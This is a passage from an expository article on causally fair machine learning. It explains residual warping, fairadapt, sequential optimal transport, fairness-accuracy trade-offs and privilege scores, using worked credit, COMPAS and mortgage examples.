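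2. Calculate everyone's residual, r = m − f(c), using the model for their own group.
3. For each woman, find the share p of women whose residuals are no higher than hers.
4. Find the men's residual at the same rank. This is the smallest value r′ for which at least a share p of men have residuals no higher than r′.
5. Add it to the men's prediction for someone with her confounders: m′ = f1(c) + r′.

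Suppose a woman earns 28, and the women's model predicts 25 for her age. Her residual is +3. To keep the example small, let there be five women and five men in the data, with these residuals:

| Rank | Women's residual | Men's residual |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4 | −7 |
| 40% | −2 | −3 |
| 60% | −1 | −1 |
| 80% | +3 | +5 |
| 100% | +4 | +6 |

Four of the five women have residuals of +3 or less, so she is at the 80th percentile. The men's residual at that rank is +5. The men's model predicts 32 for someone her age, so her warped income is 32 + 5 = 37.

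Adding the difference between the two predictions, 32 − 25 = 7, to her income would have produced only 35. The other 2 come from the greater spread of men's incomes. She is well above average for a woman, and a man with the same rank among men is further above the men's average.

Counterfactual fairness can instead use residuals as model inputs. A model that takes the raw residual treats this woman like a man whose residual is also +3, although in this small sample he would rank below the man at the 80th percentile. Warping treats her like the man at the 80th percentile, whose residual is +5. The two approaches agree when the residuals have the same distribution in both groups.

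The steps for the outcome are the same, except that both models also take income as an input. The analyst finds a woman's residual using the women's model with her real income, then finds her new outcome using the men's model with her warped income.

Pooling the residuals of all ages requires less data, but it assumes that their spread is the same at every age, which is often untrue of incomes. If young women all earn similar amounts and older women's incomes vary widely, a residual of +3 might be exceptional at 25 and ordinary at 55. The method would put both women at the 80th percentile, making the younger woman's warped income too low and the older woman's too high. Bothmann and colleagues mention that an analyst could estimate the full distributions instead, which takes more computation.

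### From warped data to a prediction

After these steps, the women's careers, incomes and outcomes have new values, while everyone's age and all the men's data are unchanged. The bank trains an ordinary prediction model on these warped records, with no fairness constraint. It leaves gender out because warping should already have removed its effects. Predictions for men can change too, since the model learns from different data about women.

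A new female applicant has no outcome yet, so the bank warps only her features. It uses the women's model already fitted to the training data to calculate her residual, finds that residual's rank among the women in the data, and adds the men's residual at the same rank to the prediction from the men's model. It then enters the result in the prediction model. A male applicant's features go in unchanged. The bank therefore has to know each applicant's gender to correct for it, which raises legal questions.

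Suppose a new female applicant is the same age as the woman in the example and earns 29. Her residual is +4, which ranks highest among the five women, so she receives the men's highest residual of +6 and a warped income of 38. If she earned 60, her warped income would still be 38, because she would still rank highest and the procedure cannot give anyone a residual larger than the largest in the reference group's data. With thousands of customers this affects very few people, but it could lower the recorded income of a woman with exceptionally high earnings.

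### Yes-or-no features

Some features have only two values. The German credit data that Bothmann and colleagues use include a variable for whether an applicant has small savings, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Everyone coded 1 is tied, so the method uses predicted probabilities to rank them.

Suppose the women's model predicts a 40% chance that an applicant has small savings, and she does have them. Her residual is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which we can assume puts her at the 75th percentile of women. If only 20% of men have small savings, the man at that percentile probably does not, and his residual might be −0.1. If the men's model predicts 0.2 for someone her age, her warped value is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A woman at the 95th percentile with the same men's prediction might be matched with a residual of 0.8, so her warped value would be 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0.

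Warped values of this kind can fall between −1 and 2. An analyst who needs a yes or no, for instance as the outcome for training a classifier, can apply a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first woman no longer has small savings in the warped world, but the second still does. Bothmann and colleagues keep the unrounded values for later warping steps because these contain more information.

The way the method distinguishes these two women is somewhat questionable. Both have small savings, so their residuals differ only because the model assigned one of them a lower probability of having small savings. If age is the only confounder, their ages determine which of them the warping moves out of the small-savings group. The method avoids choosing at random, but its ranks for a binary feature give little information about how much each woman has actually saved.

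### Which routes warping closes

In the credit score example, the gap of 6 consists of 2 direct points, 3 indirect points and 1 spurious point. With men as the reference group, the averages change as follows:

| | Women's income | Women's score | Men's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Outcome warped, income not | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Income and outcome warped | 1.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1 |

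Warping removes the direct and indirect effects of gender on the score but leaves the spurious association. The remaining one-point gap exists because the men are older, and it would exist even if gender affected nothing. A man and a woman of the same age have the same expected score after warping.

A bank that tested its warped data for demographic parity would therefore find a gap and might conclude that the method had failed. To close the gap, the bank would have to adjust women's data as if the women were older than they are. That may be a reasonable policy, but the FiND world does not require it, because its definition removes only the causal effects of gender.

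This analysis depends on the graph. If gender influenced age among applicants, for example because women had to wait longer before they could afford a mortgage, the last point would be an indirect effect and the bank should have warped age as well.

### Choosing the reference group

Under the definition of the FiND world, the analyst could give women the incomes of men, give men the incomes of women, or move both groups' incomes to somewhere in between. Bothmann and colleagues consider these worlds equally valid, since gender has no effect in any of them.

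With women as the reference group in the credit score example, men's average score falls from 8.5 to 3.5 and women's stays at 2.5. The gap is 1, as it is with men as the reference group, but everyone's score is much lower than in that case. The choice of reference group makes no difference to a bank that lends to the best 100 applicants, but a bank that lends to everyone with a score above 6 would approve far more people if it used men.

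The remaining gap can also depend on which group is the reference. It equals the spurious part, which has two possible values when income counts more for men than for women. Warping women to men leaves a gap of 1.2 points, and warping men to women leaves 1.0.

In Plečko and Meinshausen's example, a model predicts reoffending, and race is the protected attribute. The model predicts fewer reoffences if white defendants are the reference group than if Black defendants are. To avoid choosing one group, they suggest adapting the data once to each group, predicting the outcome in both versions and averaging the two probabilities. Using the average is still a decision about the general level of risk, but it does not make either group the standard.

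As a practical rule, Bothmann and colleagues recommend warping the smaller group towards the larger one, so that there are more people from whom to estimate the reference distribution.

### Fair twins

Plečko and Meinshausen's method, available as the R package fairadapt, is the most similar to residual warping. It calculates what a person's record would have been with the protected attribute at its reference value, sometimes called the person's "fair twin". In their example, gender affects education and salary, which both affect loan repayment. A woman with more education than 60% of women gets the education level of a man with more education than 60% of men. The program then finds her salary rank among women with her real education level and gives her the salary at that rank among men with her adapted education level.

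To find these ranks, fairadapt normally uses quantile regression forests. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people into small groups with similar characteristics. An ordinary forest uses the groups to predict an average, while a quantile regression forest uses them to estimate the whole distribution, including, for example, the salary that 80% of similar people fall below. This method can therefore allow for salaries that vary more at some education levels than at others, which the pooled residuals cannot do. However, it needs enough data to estimate the distributions well.

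Plečko and Meinshausen show how the adaptation changed the values for several 30-year-old non-white men in the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the reference group. One man's count of prior offences fell from 4 to 3, and another's from 17 to 13. A third man's fell from 20 to 11, and his juvenile felonies from two to none. They suggest that such comparisons could help explain a prediction to the person concerned, but add that this use depends on the untestable assumption about ranks.

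For features with only two values, fairadapt uses chance. Suppose 50% of men and 40% of women have some qualification. To bring women up to 50%, the program must give it to one in six of the women who lack it:

0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6

If the program has no other information about them, it picks those women at random. Plečko and Meinshausen considered giving each of them a value of one-sixth instead, but a yes-or-no classifier would then treat them all alike, and either answer would be wrong for the group as a whole. Random selection makes the group totals correct, but two women with identical records can get different decisions.

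Another difference is that fairadapt sets the protected attribute itself to the reference value, whereas Bothmann and colleagues change only the mediators and the outcome, partly to avoid philosophical objections to changing someone's gender or race. When no variable is exempt from correction, the formulas for a numerical feature are otherwise much the same. fairadapt also lets the analyst exempt features through which the protected attribute's influence seems acceptable, and train the prediction model on either real or adapted data, as long as the predictions use adapted features.

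The original version of fairadapt could not handle a spurious route, because it assumed that the protected attribute was not associated with any confounder. Plečko and Meinshausen found that this assumption was false in the Adult census data, where women and men differed in age and race. They attributed this to how the data had been collected, and selected a subset of the records to reduce the association before applying the method.

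### Transport along a causal graph

Matching by rank is also the solution to an old problem in mathematics. Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, as if moving a pile of earth into a new shape. For a single numerical feature, and a cost that rises ever more steeply with distance, the cheapest plan sends each value to the value of equal rank:

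T(x) = F1⁻¹(F0(x))

Here F0 converts a woman's value into her rank among women, and F1⁻¹ converts that rank into a man's value. If both distributions are normal, with means μ0 and μ1 and standard deviations σ0 and σ1, the formula becomes

T(x) = μ1 + (σ1/σ0)(x − μ0)

In the income example, the mean incomes at the woman's age are 25 for women and 32 for men. If men's incomes are 5/3 times as spread out as women's, her income of 28 becomes 32 + (5/3) × 3 = 37, as before.

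With several features, people no longer have a single rank. A woman may be high in education and low in income, and it is not obvious which man is equal in rank to her. Multivariate optimal transport chooses the pairing that minimises the total distance over all features. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024) point out in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* that the resulting map is hard to interpret, rarely has a simple formula, and usually has to be recalculated for new people. It also does not depend on which features cause which.

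Their alternative, sequential transport, follows the causal graph. The analyst orders the features so that causes come before effects and transports them one at a time. A value's rank among people with the same values of the feature's parents in the graph becomes the new value's rank among people in the reference group who have the already transported values of those parents. These are the same steps as in the formulas for warping, but the estimation differs. To find the distribution of income among people with a certain education, for example, the program gives more weight to people whose education is close to that level.

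Fernandes Machado and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented person in group 0 who has two features, x1 and x2, and a score of 18.24%. They calculate what the score would be in group 1 under two different graphs:

| Change | x1 affects x2 | x2 affects x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group alone | −10.66 points | −10.66 points |
| First feature transported | +15.63 (x1) | +14.51 (x2) |
| Second feature transported | +38.18 (x2) | +34.24 (x1) |
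| Final score | 61.40% | 56.34% |

Changing the features one at a time shows where the change in the score comes from. Here, the direct effect of belonging to group 1 is unfavourable, but the effects of the two features more than offset it. Reversing one arrow in the causal graph changes the result by 5 points with the same data. Multivariate transport gives 56.5%, close to the result for the second graph, but this is not evidence that the second graph is right.

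The choice of method can matter less in practice. In data on law students, Fernandes Machado and colleagues found that fairadapt, multivariate transport and sequential transport gave average corrections for Black students within about one percentage point of each other.

The choice of features to move can matter much more. In the credit score example, an analyst could map the women's ages, incomes and scores jointly onto the men's. The women's average score would then be 8.5, the same as the men's. But the analyst would have closed the last point of the gap by making the women older, as if gender had caused their age.

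## How well warping works, and what it does to accuracy and fairness metrics

Researchers can't observe what a woman would have earned if gender had no effect, so they can compare warped values with the right answers only in a simulation. In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann and colleagues simulated loan applicants, each with a gender, an age, a loan size, a savings level (small or not) and a credit risk (good or bad). In the simulated real world, gender affects loan size, savings and risk. They then generated the matching FiND world by drawing the women's values from the men's distributions.

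They repeated this 1,000 times, each time with 10,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. About 31% of the applicants were women. The analyst's causal graph was correct in every run. They corrected the real-world data with residual warping and with fairadapt, then trained a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting probabilities, on each version.

| | Real data | Residual warping | fairadapt |
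|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between men's and women's predictions | 0.112 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Range of the gap in the middle 95% of runs | 0.097 to 0.128 | −0.015 to 0.012 | −0.027 to 0.029 |
| Average rank correlation with the FiND world | | 0.893 | 0.811 |
| Runs in which women's average correction did not differ detectably from the true one | | 81% | 49% |

Both methods removed nearly all of the 11-point gap. The average remaining gap was slightly closer to zero with fairadapt, but its results varied about twice as much between runs. This variation matters because a bank would apply the method only once.

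A method can close the gap and still get individual predictions wrong. Suppose three women would have repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in the FiND world, and a method gives them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. Their average is right, but all three predictions are wrong. The rank correlation would reveal this error. It would not reveal the error if the method gave them 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, because their order would be right even though each prediction is 20 percentage points too low. A bank that lends to individuals needs a method that does well on both the gap and the rank correlation.

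The simulation favoured residual warping in one respect, because the method's models used the same families of distributions that had generated the data, while fairadapt ran on its default settings and had to learn the distributions from scratch. The simulation also used the same random seed for both worlds, so a woman with a large loan for her age in one world tended to have one in the other, which is close to assuming that people keep their rank. The correlation of 0.893 therefore shows how well the method estimates FiND-world values when that assumption roughly holds, but is not evidence that it holds for real people.

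### Reversing the reference group

When Bothmann and colleagues warped men towards women instead, the general level of the predictions changed, as expected, but people's ranking changed little. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.96 for residual warping and 0.98 for fairadapt. The remaining gap rose slightly to 0.007 for residual warping and stayed at 0.001 for fairadapt. They attribute the small loss of precision to having fewer women from whom to estimate the target distributions, and conclude that the direction of warping has no relevant effect on performance.

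Their appendix gives some reason for doubt. It compares women and men on five common metrics, such as accuracy and the share of favourable predictions, and counts a metric as passed if the two groups' values are within about 5% of each other. Predictions from the real data passed 1.4 of the five on average. Warping women towards men raised the average to 4.7, about the same as in the true FiND world. Warping men towards women raised it only to 2.5, although the average in the true FiND world for that direction was 4.6.

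In the warped world, women who were bad risks received a favourable prediction 44% more often than men who were bad risks. In the FiND world, the two rates were equal. The paper does not accept such metrics as a test of fairness, but here they show that the warped world differs from the world it should reproduce. fairadapt passed 4.3 in both directions.

### German credit applicants

The paper also applies both methods to the German credit data, which cover 1,000 applicants. The causal graph was chosen for illustration and is not defended as the true one. With residual warping, every woman in the test set became more likely to be classed as a good risk, while men's predictions did not change significantly on average.

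Warping changed savings far more than loan size. On a normalised scale, the difference between the real and warped worlds was 0.24 for savings and 0.01 for loan size, and fairadapt gave similar results. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that savings show the strongest effect of gender.

Young women gained most from warping. For one 22-year-old with small savings, the predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The four women with the largest increases were all aged 20 to 22, and warping moved all four out of the small-savings group. The method may partly explain this, because age affects which women residual warping moves. If small savings are common among young women, it moves young women out of that group first. fairadapt relies more on chance for features like savings, and its four largest increases were for women aged 24, 26, 27 and 37.

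The model trained on real data classified 71% of women and 71% of men correctly. With residual warping, the figures were 75% for women and 70% for men, and with fairadapt 69% and 72%. The test set had only 200 people, so the four-point rise for women amounts to perhaps two or three people. The 75% also measures agreement with warped outcomes that the method itself produced, so it does not mean that the bank would predict more women's actual repayments correctly.

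### Predictions of reoffending

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues tried residual warping on the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the reference group. They warped non-white defendants' prior offences, degree of charge and recorded reoffending, and compared models trained on the real and warped data. In the warped world, the predicted probability of reoffending within two years was 9.2 percentage points lower on average for non-white defendants, although it was higher for 24% of them. It was almost unchanged on average for white defendants.

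A correction for racial disadvantage can raise some of these predictions because it changes the model as well as the records. In the real-world model, each additional prior offence multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.16. In the warped-world model, it multiplies them by only 1.05. A long record therefore counts for less, and so does a clean one:

| Defendant | Prior offences, real | Prior offences, warped | Prediction, real | Prediction, warped |
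|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white man, 63 | 23 | 15 | 83% | 30% |
| White woman, 50 | 30 | 30 | 94% | 53% |
| Non-white man, 54 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 22% |

The authors classify people like the 54-year-old as having benefited from discrimination in the real world, but a change in one coefficient is weak evidence for this. Prior offences may predict reoffending less well in a world without racial effects, for instance if police no longer arrested non-white people more readily. But random errors in the warped outcomes would also weaken the relation between prior offences and reoffending. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and the authors present it only as an illustration.

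### Why fairness metrics conflict

Many researchers judge a model by its error rates in each group. Three common requirements are equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, and predictive parity, which means that the same share of flagged people in each group have the outcome. The impossibility theorem shows that a model cannot meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in each group (equal base rates).

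Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A model flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
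| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The false positive rates have to differ. If p is the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Once PPV and FNR are equal in both groups, only p can vary, and the false positive rate varies with it.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that the conflict disappears in the FiND world. If gender affects neither the features nor the outcome, both groups have the same base rate, which is one of the theorem's two exceptions. A model that uses only FiND-world features then makes the same kinds of predictions and errors for both groups, so it meets all three requirements and demographic parity.

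Besides the absence of causal effects, this argument needs gender to have no association with the confounders, which Leininger and colleagues assume. In the credit score example, a one-point gap remained after warping because the men were older. If a bank turned those scores into yes-or-no outcomes, the base rates would generally differ even in the FiND world, and the theorem would apply again.

### Accuracy on real and warped outcomes

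Fairness also conflicts with accuracy. Requiring a model to be fair rules out some of the models that could have fitted the data, so the best model left is usually less accurate than the best one overall, and never more accurate. Leininger and colleagues argue that if discrimination shaped the outcomes in the data, accuracy on those outcomes is the wrong measure.

To test this, they simulated loan applications 25 times and trained a series of models on the real-world data. Each model minimised

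prediction error + λ × |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

with λ rising from zero until the gap almost vanished. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On real-world test data, AUC fell as λ rose. When they tested the same models on FiND-world data, AUC rose. It also rose on data corrected with fairadapt or residual warping.

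They then trained models directly on each version of the data, without a penalty. They did the same with 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The table gives the gaps between groups in percentage points.

| | Favourable predictions | False positives | False negatives | Predictive parity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
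| Simulation, real data | 17.5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, FiND world | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warped | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.893 |
| Mortgages, real data | 19.1 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.712 |
| Mortgages, warped | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.713 |

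Both corrections shrink the large gaps while barely lowering AUC, although predictive parity in the simulation was better before correction. In the mortgage example, the outcome is whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the applicant repaid it. A high AUC therefore means that the model predicts what lenders would have decided if race had had no effect on their decisions or on the applicants' finances, but it does not show that those decisions would have been sound.

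### Nobody observes a warped outcome

Leininger and colleagues propose a practical check on warping. If AUC on the corrected data rises as the penalty increases, they conclude that the correction has reproduced the FiND world. But this pattern can appear in any data where the two groups have similar outcomes. For example, if an analyst changed randomly chosen rejections of Black applicants to approvals until the approval rates matched, a model with equal average predictions might do better than one that still predicted a racial gap. Equal outcomes also do not rule out causal effects, because effects can cancel out, as in the university that discriminated against men but admitted both sexes at the same rate.

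Real outcomes cannot show whether a warped-world model is correct, because its predictions are about the FiND world. Suppose a bank lends to 100 women whose chance of repaying is 80% according to the warped-world model and 60% according to the real-world model. If 60 of them repay, the real-world model was right about this world. That result does not refute the warped-world model, and 80 repayments would not have confirmed it. The bank still loses money on 40 loans after pricing them for 20 defaults, and accuracy measured in the FiND world leaves out this loss.

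In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues leave the question of how to measure a warping method's validity to future work. Measuring validity is a problem for counterfactual methods in general. Anthis and Veitch (2023) note in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that group metrics are less intuitive than counterfactual fairness but easier to observe.

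Even assigning gender at random would not test the assumption that people keep their rank, because we would still observe only one of each person's two possible incomes. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* describes two models that differ only in whether people keep their rank and that no experiment could tell apart.

### The accuracy cost of each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure accuracy against real outcomes and reach a less comfortable conclusion. They train a predictor with no constraint, then train others from which they remove the direct, indirect or spurious effect, or some combination. The cost of removing a path is

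excess loss = average error after removal − average error before removal

The excess loss from removing a path can depend on which paths have already been removed, so it is averaged over all six possible orders. The reduction in the prediction gap from each removal is then divided by the excess loss to find where a developer gains the most equality for a given loss of accuracy.

Their simplest example has two equally large groups and an outcome

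Y = αA + γM + noise

A predictor without the direct effect uses only γM. Its predictions are off by an extra α for the half of the population with A = 1, so the average squared error rises by α²/2. Removing the indirect effect as well means the predictor must ignore M. This increases the error by more than the influence of A on M would suggest, because the predictor also loses information about how M varies within each group. Warping keeps that information, so a warped predictor still distinguishes a high-earning woman from a low-earning one. However, it uses gender to correct income, which gives gender a direct effect on the prediction that offsets its effect through income.

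The authors applied the measure to three datasets:

- In the 2018 census data on government employees' pay, removing the indirect effect of gender cost the most accuracy. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap most for each unit of accuracy lost.
- In COMPAS, removing the indirect effect of race cost about 12% of AUC and narrowed the gap by 5 points. Removing the spurious effect cost about 6% and narrowed it by 3 points, a slightly better rate of exchange. The direct effect made almost no difference.
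- In data on credit card defaults, removing the indirect effect of gender cost about 5% of AUC and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points. The direct and spurious effects were too small to matter.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. The Wisconsin experiment is consistent with this, since AUC also fell on real data as the penalty rose. The disagreement is about which outcomes a model should predict. Accuracy on real data also matters in law, because a business necessity defence depends partly on how much of it an employer or lender would lose by giving up the practice.

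### Policies that leave everyone worse off

A more radical criticism is that causally fair decisions can harm the people they are meant to protect. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagine a college with 100,000 applicants and a limited number of places. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. Its decision makers all want more graduates, but they differ in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from the disadvantaged group.

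A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every one of these decision makers would prefer another policy within the same limit on places. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a college that follows any of several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness, will have a strongly Pareto dominated policy in almost every situation. In their example, the college could have had both more graduates and a more diverse class. The policies that are not dominated admit everyone whose expected benefit is above a threshold, which may differ by race.

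For counterfactual fairness, the result in their example is extreme. The college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. The argument goes as follows:

1. Find the race and score with the highest chance of admission, say 90%.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires applicants with that record to have the same chance, on average, if their race had been different.
3. With a different race, they could have had any score. Their counterfactual chance is therefore an average over all scores in the other group.
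4. No score has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every score in the other group has a chance of exactly 90%.
5. The same reasoning in the other direction extends the 90% to every score in the first group.

Because places are limited, this common chance must then fall to the share of applicants the college can admit. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

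The third step does not hold if each score has only one counterpart. If race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, say 50 points, a college that sets its thresholds 50 points apart is counterfactually fair and can still select by score. Nilforoshan and colleagues give this example but regard such a fixed relation as the exception, since race probably affects people's scores differently.

Warping relies on a relation of this kind, because it matches people by rank. If people really would keep their ranks, which cannot be tested, the lottery result does not apply. Neither does the proof that counterfactually fair policies are almost always dominated, because it requires a person's possible scores to vary more freely. A single threshold on warped scores is in effect a separate threshold for each group on real scores, and undominated policies take this form.

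Someone could object that the decision makers in the proof care about graduates and diversity, but not about treating an applicant as the college would have treated her had her race been different. A person who does value this may still prefer a policy with fewer graduates and less diversity. This objection is weaker for the lottery, which disadvantaged applicants with high scores would have good reason to reject. The proof also gives no reason to prefer the usual error-rate metrics to causal ones, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for equal error rates.

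## Privilege scores: how much each path contributes to one person's disadvantage

A bank that has warped its data can make two predictions for each applicant, one from a model trained on the real data and one from a model trained on the warped data. In *Privilege Scores*, presented at the FAccT conference on algorithmic fairness in June 2026, Bothmann and colleagues use the difference to estimate how much a protected attribute has helped or harmed each applicant. They then divide part of the difference among the arrows that leave the attribute in the causal graph.

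### Two predictions for each person

Let x be a person's real features and x′ their warped features. R is the model trained on real data and W the model trained on warped data. Then

privilege score = R(x) − W(x′)

If the models predict something good, such as loan approval, a negative score means the person's predicted chance of getting it is lower than it would be in the FiND world. A score of −0.2 means that chance is 20 percentage points lower.

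Both predictions come from a limited sample, so the score needs a margin of error, which the bank estimates by bootstrapping. It draws a new training set at random from the old one, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the warping and prediction models and recalculates the score. After 100 repetitions, the range of the middle 90% of the scores is a 90% confidence interval.

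Bothmann and colleagues suggest that a college could use the score to decide who qualifies for affirmative action. In their invented example, a law school rejects Bell, a woman of colour, because a model predicts that she is too unlikely to complete the course. Her privilege score is −0.2, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.3 to −0.13. That is below a threshold the school has set, so it admits her after all.

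Bell's interval reflects only chance variation in the data. It does not account for possible errors in the causal graph, or for the possibility that she would not have kept her rank in a fairer world.

### Changing the features, then the model

The two predictions differ in both the features and the model. To separate the two changes, add and subtract the prediction that the real-world model makes from the warped features:

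R(x) − W(x′) = [R(x) − R(x′)] + [R(x′) − W(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the person's features while the model stays the same. The second is a remainder, the effect of changing the model once the features have changed.

The woman in the credit score example has an income of 0.8 in the real world and 1.8 after warping. If the real-world model has gender as an input and has learned the score equation correctly, it predicts 3.4 from her real income and 6.4 from her warped income. The warped-world model predicts 8.4. Her privilege score is therefore 3.4 − 8.4 = −5. The change in income contributes −3, which matches the indirect effect of gender in that example, and the remaining −2 matches the direct effect.

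The match breaks down easily. If the bank had no record of income, the whole −5 would fall into the remainder. If the bank left gender out of the real-world model, income would partly stand in for gender, and some of the direct effect would move into the income part.

The remainder also includes interactions. In the version of the example where income counts for more if the applicant is a man, the warped-world prediction is 10.2 and the privilege score is −6.8. The income part is still −3, so the remainder grows to −3.8. Of this, 2 points are the direct effect and 1.8 arise because the warped-world model gives more weight to her income. With real data, estimation errors in the two models also affect the remainder. A large remainder can therefore come from direct discrimination, missing mediators, interactions or a poor fit, and is not proof of any of them.

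The bank could also change the model first and then the features. In the interaction example, this order would make the income part −4 and the remainder −2.8. Bothmann and colleagues define both versions, but their main results use the real-world model for the features.

Warping does not change the features of people in the reference group, so for them R(x) equals R(x′) and the remainder is the entire score. If men are the reference group, the method can therefore attribute a woman's disadvantage to her income or career, but not a man's advantage to his.

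### Dividing the change among the arrows

When several arrows leave the protected attribute, the effect of removing one can depend on which others the analyst has already removed. Privilege scores deal with this by averaging over the possible orders of removal, which was also one way to deal with interacting routes in the earlier decomposition of an average gap. The method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's winnings by giving each player the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the team could assemble.

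Here the players are the arrows from the protected attribute to the features. For a set of arrows S, let x_S be the person's features after the analyst has removed exactly those arrows. The value of the set is

v(S) = R(x) − R(x_S)

The value of the empty set is zero, and the value of all the arrows together is R(x) − R(x′), the first bracket above. An arrow's privilege score contribution is the average, over all orders, of

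v(S with the arrow) − v(S)

where S contains the arrows that come before it.

Suppose a woman's gender affects how large a loan she requests and whether she has savings, but neither of these affects the other. The real-world model gives her a 40% chance of approval. The same model would give her 45% if only the loan size were warped, 60% if only savings were warped, and 75% if both were.

| Order of removal | Loan size | Savings | Total |
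|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size first | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Savings first | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.35 |

The contributions add up to the full feature part because each step in an order starts where the previous one ended. An arrow that never changes the prediction gets zero, and two arrows that always make the same difference get equal shares. With k arrows there are k! orders (6 for three arrows, 24 for four), so the calculation is quick for the small graphs that analysts usually draw. If two arrows can reach the same feature, the analyst also has to warp that feature for one arrow at a time, which is harder.

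Bothmann and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented woman called Amina, whose privilege score is −0.67. She has neither a career in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) nor a leadership role, so both features are 0. Warping raises them to 0.6 and 0.2.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| STEM career | −0.25 |
| Leadership role | −0.12 |
| Remainder | −0.30 |
| Privilege score | −0.67 |

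The confidence intervals for the STEM career and the remainder exclude zero, but the one for the leadership role does not. Amina could reasonably say that gender lowered her prediction through her choice of career, and that another part of her disadvantage comes from something these two features do not capture. But these results do not justify calling the −0.30 discrimination by whoever is judging her application.

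SHAP, a popular tool for explaining machine learning predictions, already uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among its input features. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, points out that SHAP may assign a large share of a mortgage decision to an applicant's debts without revealing whether the debts are an ordinary sign of risk or a result of historical inequality. Privilege score contributions address that question by dividing up the effects of race or gender instead of the effects of all features. This requires the analyst to supply a causal graph.

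### Errors for individuals in a simulation

Bothmann and colleagues tested the estimates on 50 sets of 1,000 loan applicants. They simulated the applicants much as in the earlier test of warping, so they knew each person's true privilege score. The prediction model was a random forest, and the analyst's graph was correct.

| | Residual warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (bias) | 0.002 | −0.001 |
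| Mean squared error | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| True scores inside the 90% interval | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| Average width of the interval | 0.292 | 0.296 |

The bias is negligible because the errors cancel out across people, but the typical error for one person is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.012). The intervals contain the true score more often than the intended 90%, so they are wider than they need to be. At the average width of 0.29, an interval centred on −0.1 would include zero. A college that required clear evidence of disadvantage would therefore turn down many applicants with real but moderate disadvantages.

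The estimated contributions of the two arrows had a bias of at most 0.003. For loan size, about 95% of the true contributions fell inside the 90% intervals with either method. For savings, the figure was 92% with fairadapt and 87% with residual warping, which is slightly below the 90% target. Both methods did worse when the graph was wrong.

### Mortgage applications in three places

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American lenders to report their mortgage applications. Bothmann and colleagues used the 2022 records from Louisiana, Wisconsin and New York County (Manhattan). The outcome is whether the lender made the loan. Race (white or non-white) is the protected attribute, and sex and being over 62 are the confounders. The mediators are the loan amount, whether the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is below 36%, and whether the loan is for buying a home.

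The table shows non-white applicants' average scores, computed with residual warping. The Louisiana test set contains 14,758 applications of all races, a fifth of the state's records.

| | Louisiana | Wisconsin | New York County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege score | −0.249 | −0.102 | −0.039 |
| Loan amount | −0.033 | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Debt ratio | −0.010 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| Loan purpose | −0.024 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
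| Remainder | −0.183 | −0.122 | −0.057 |

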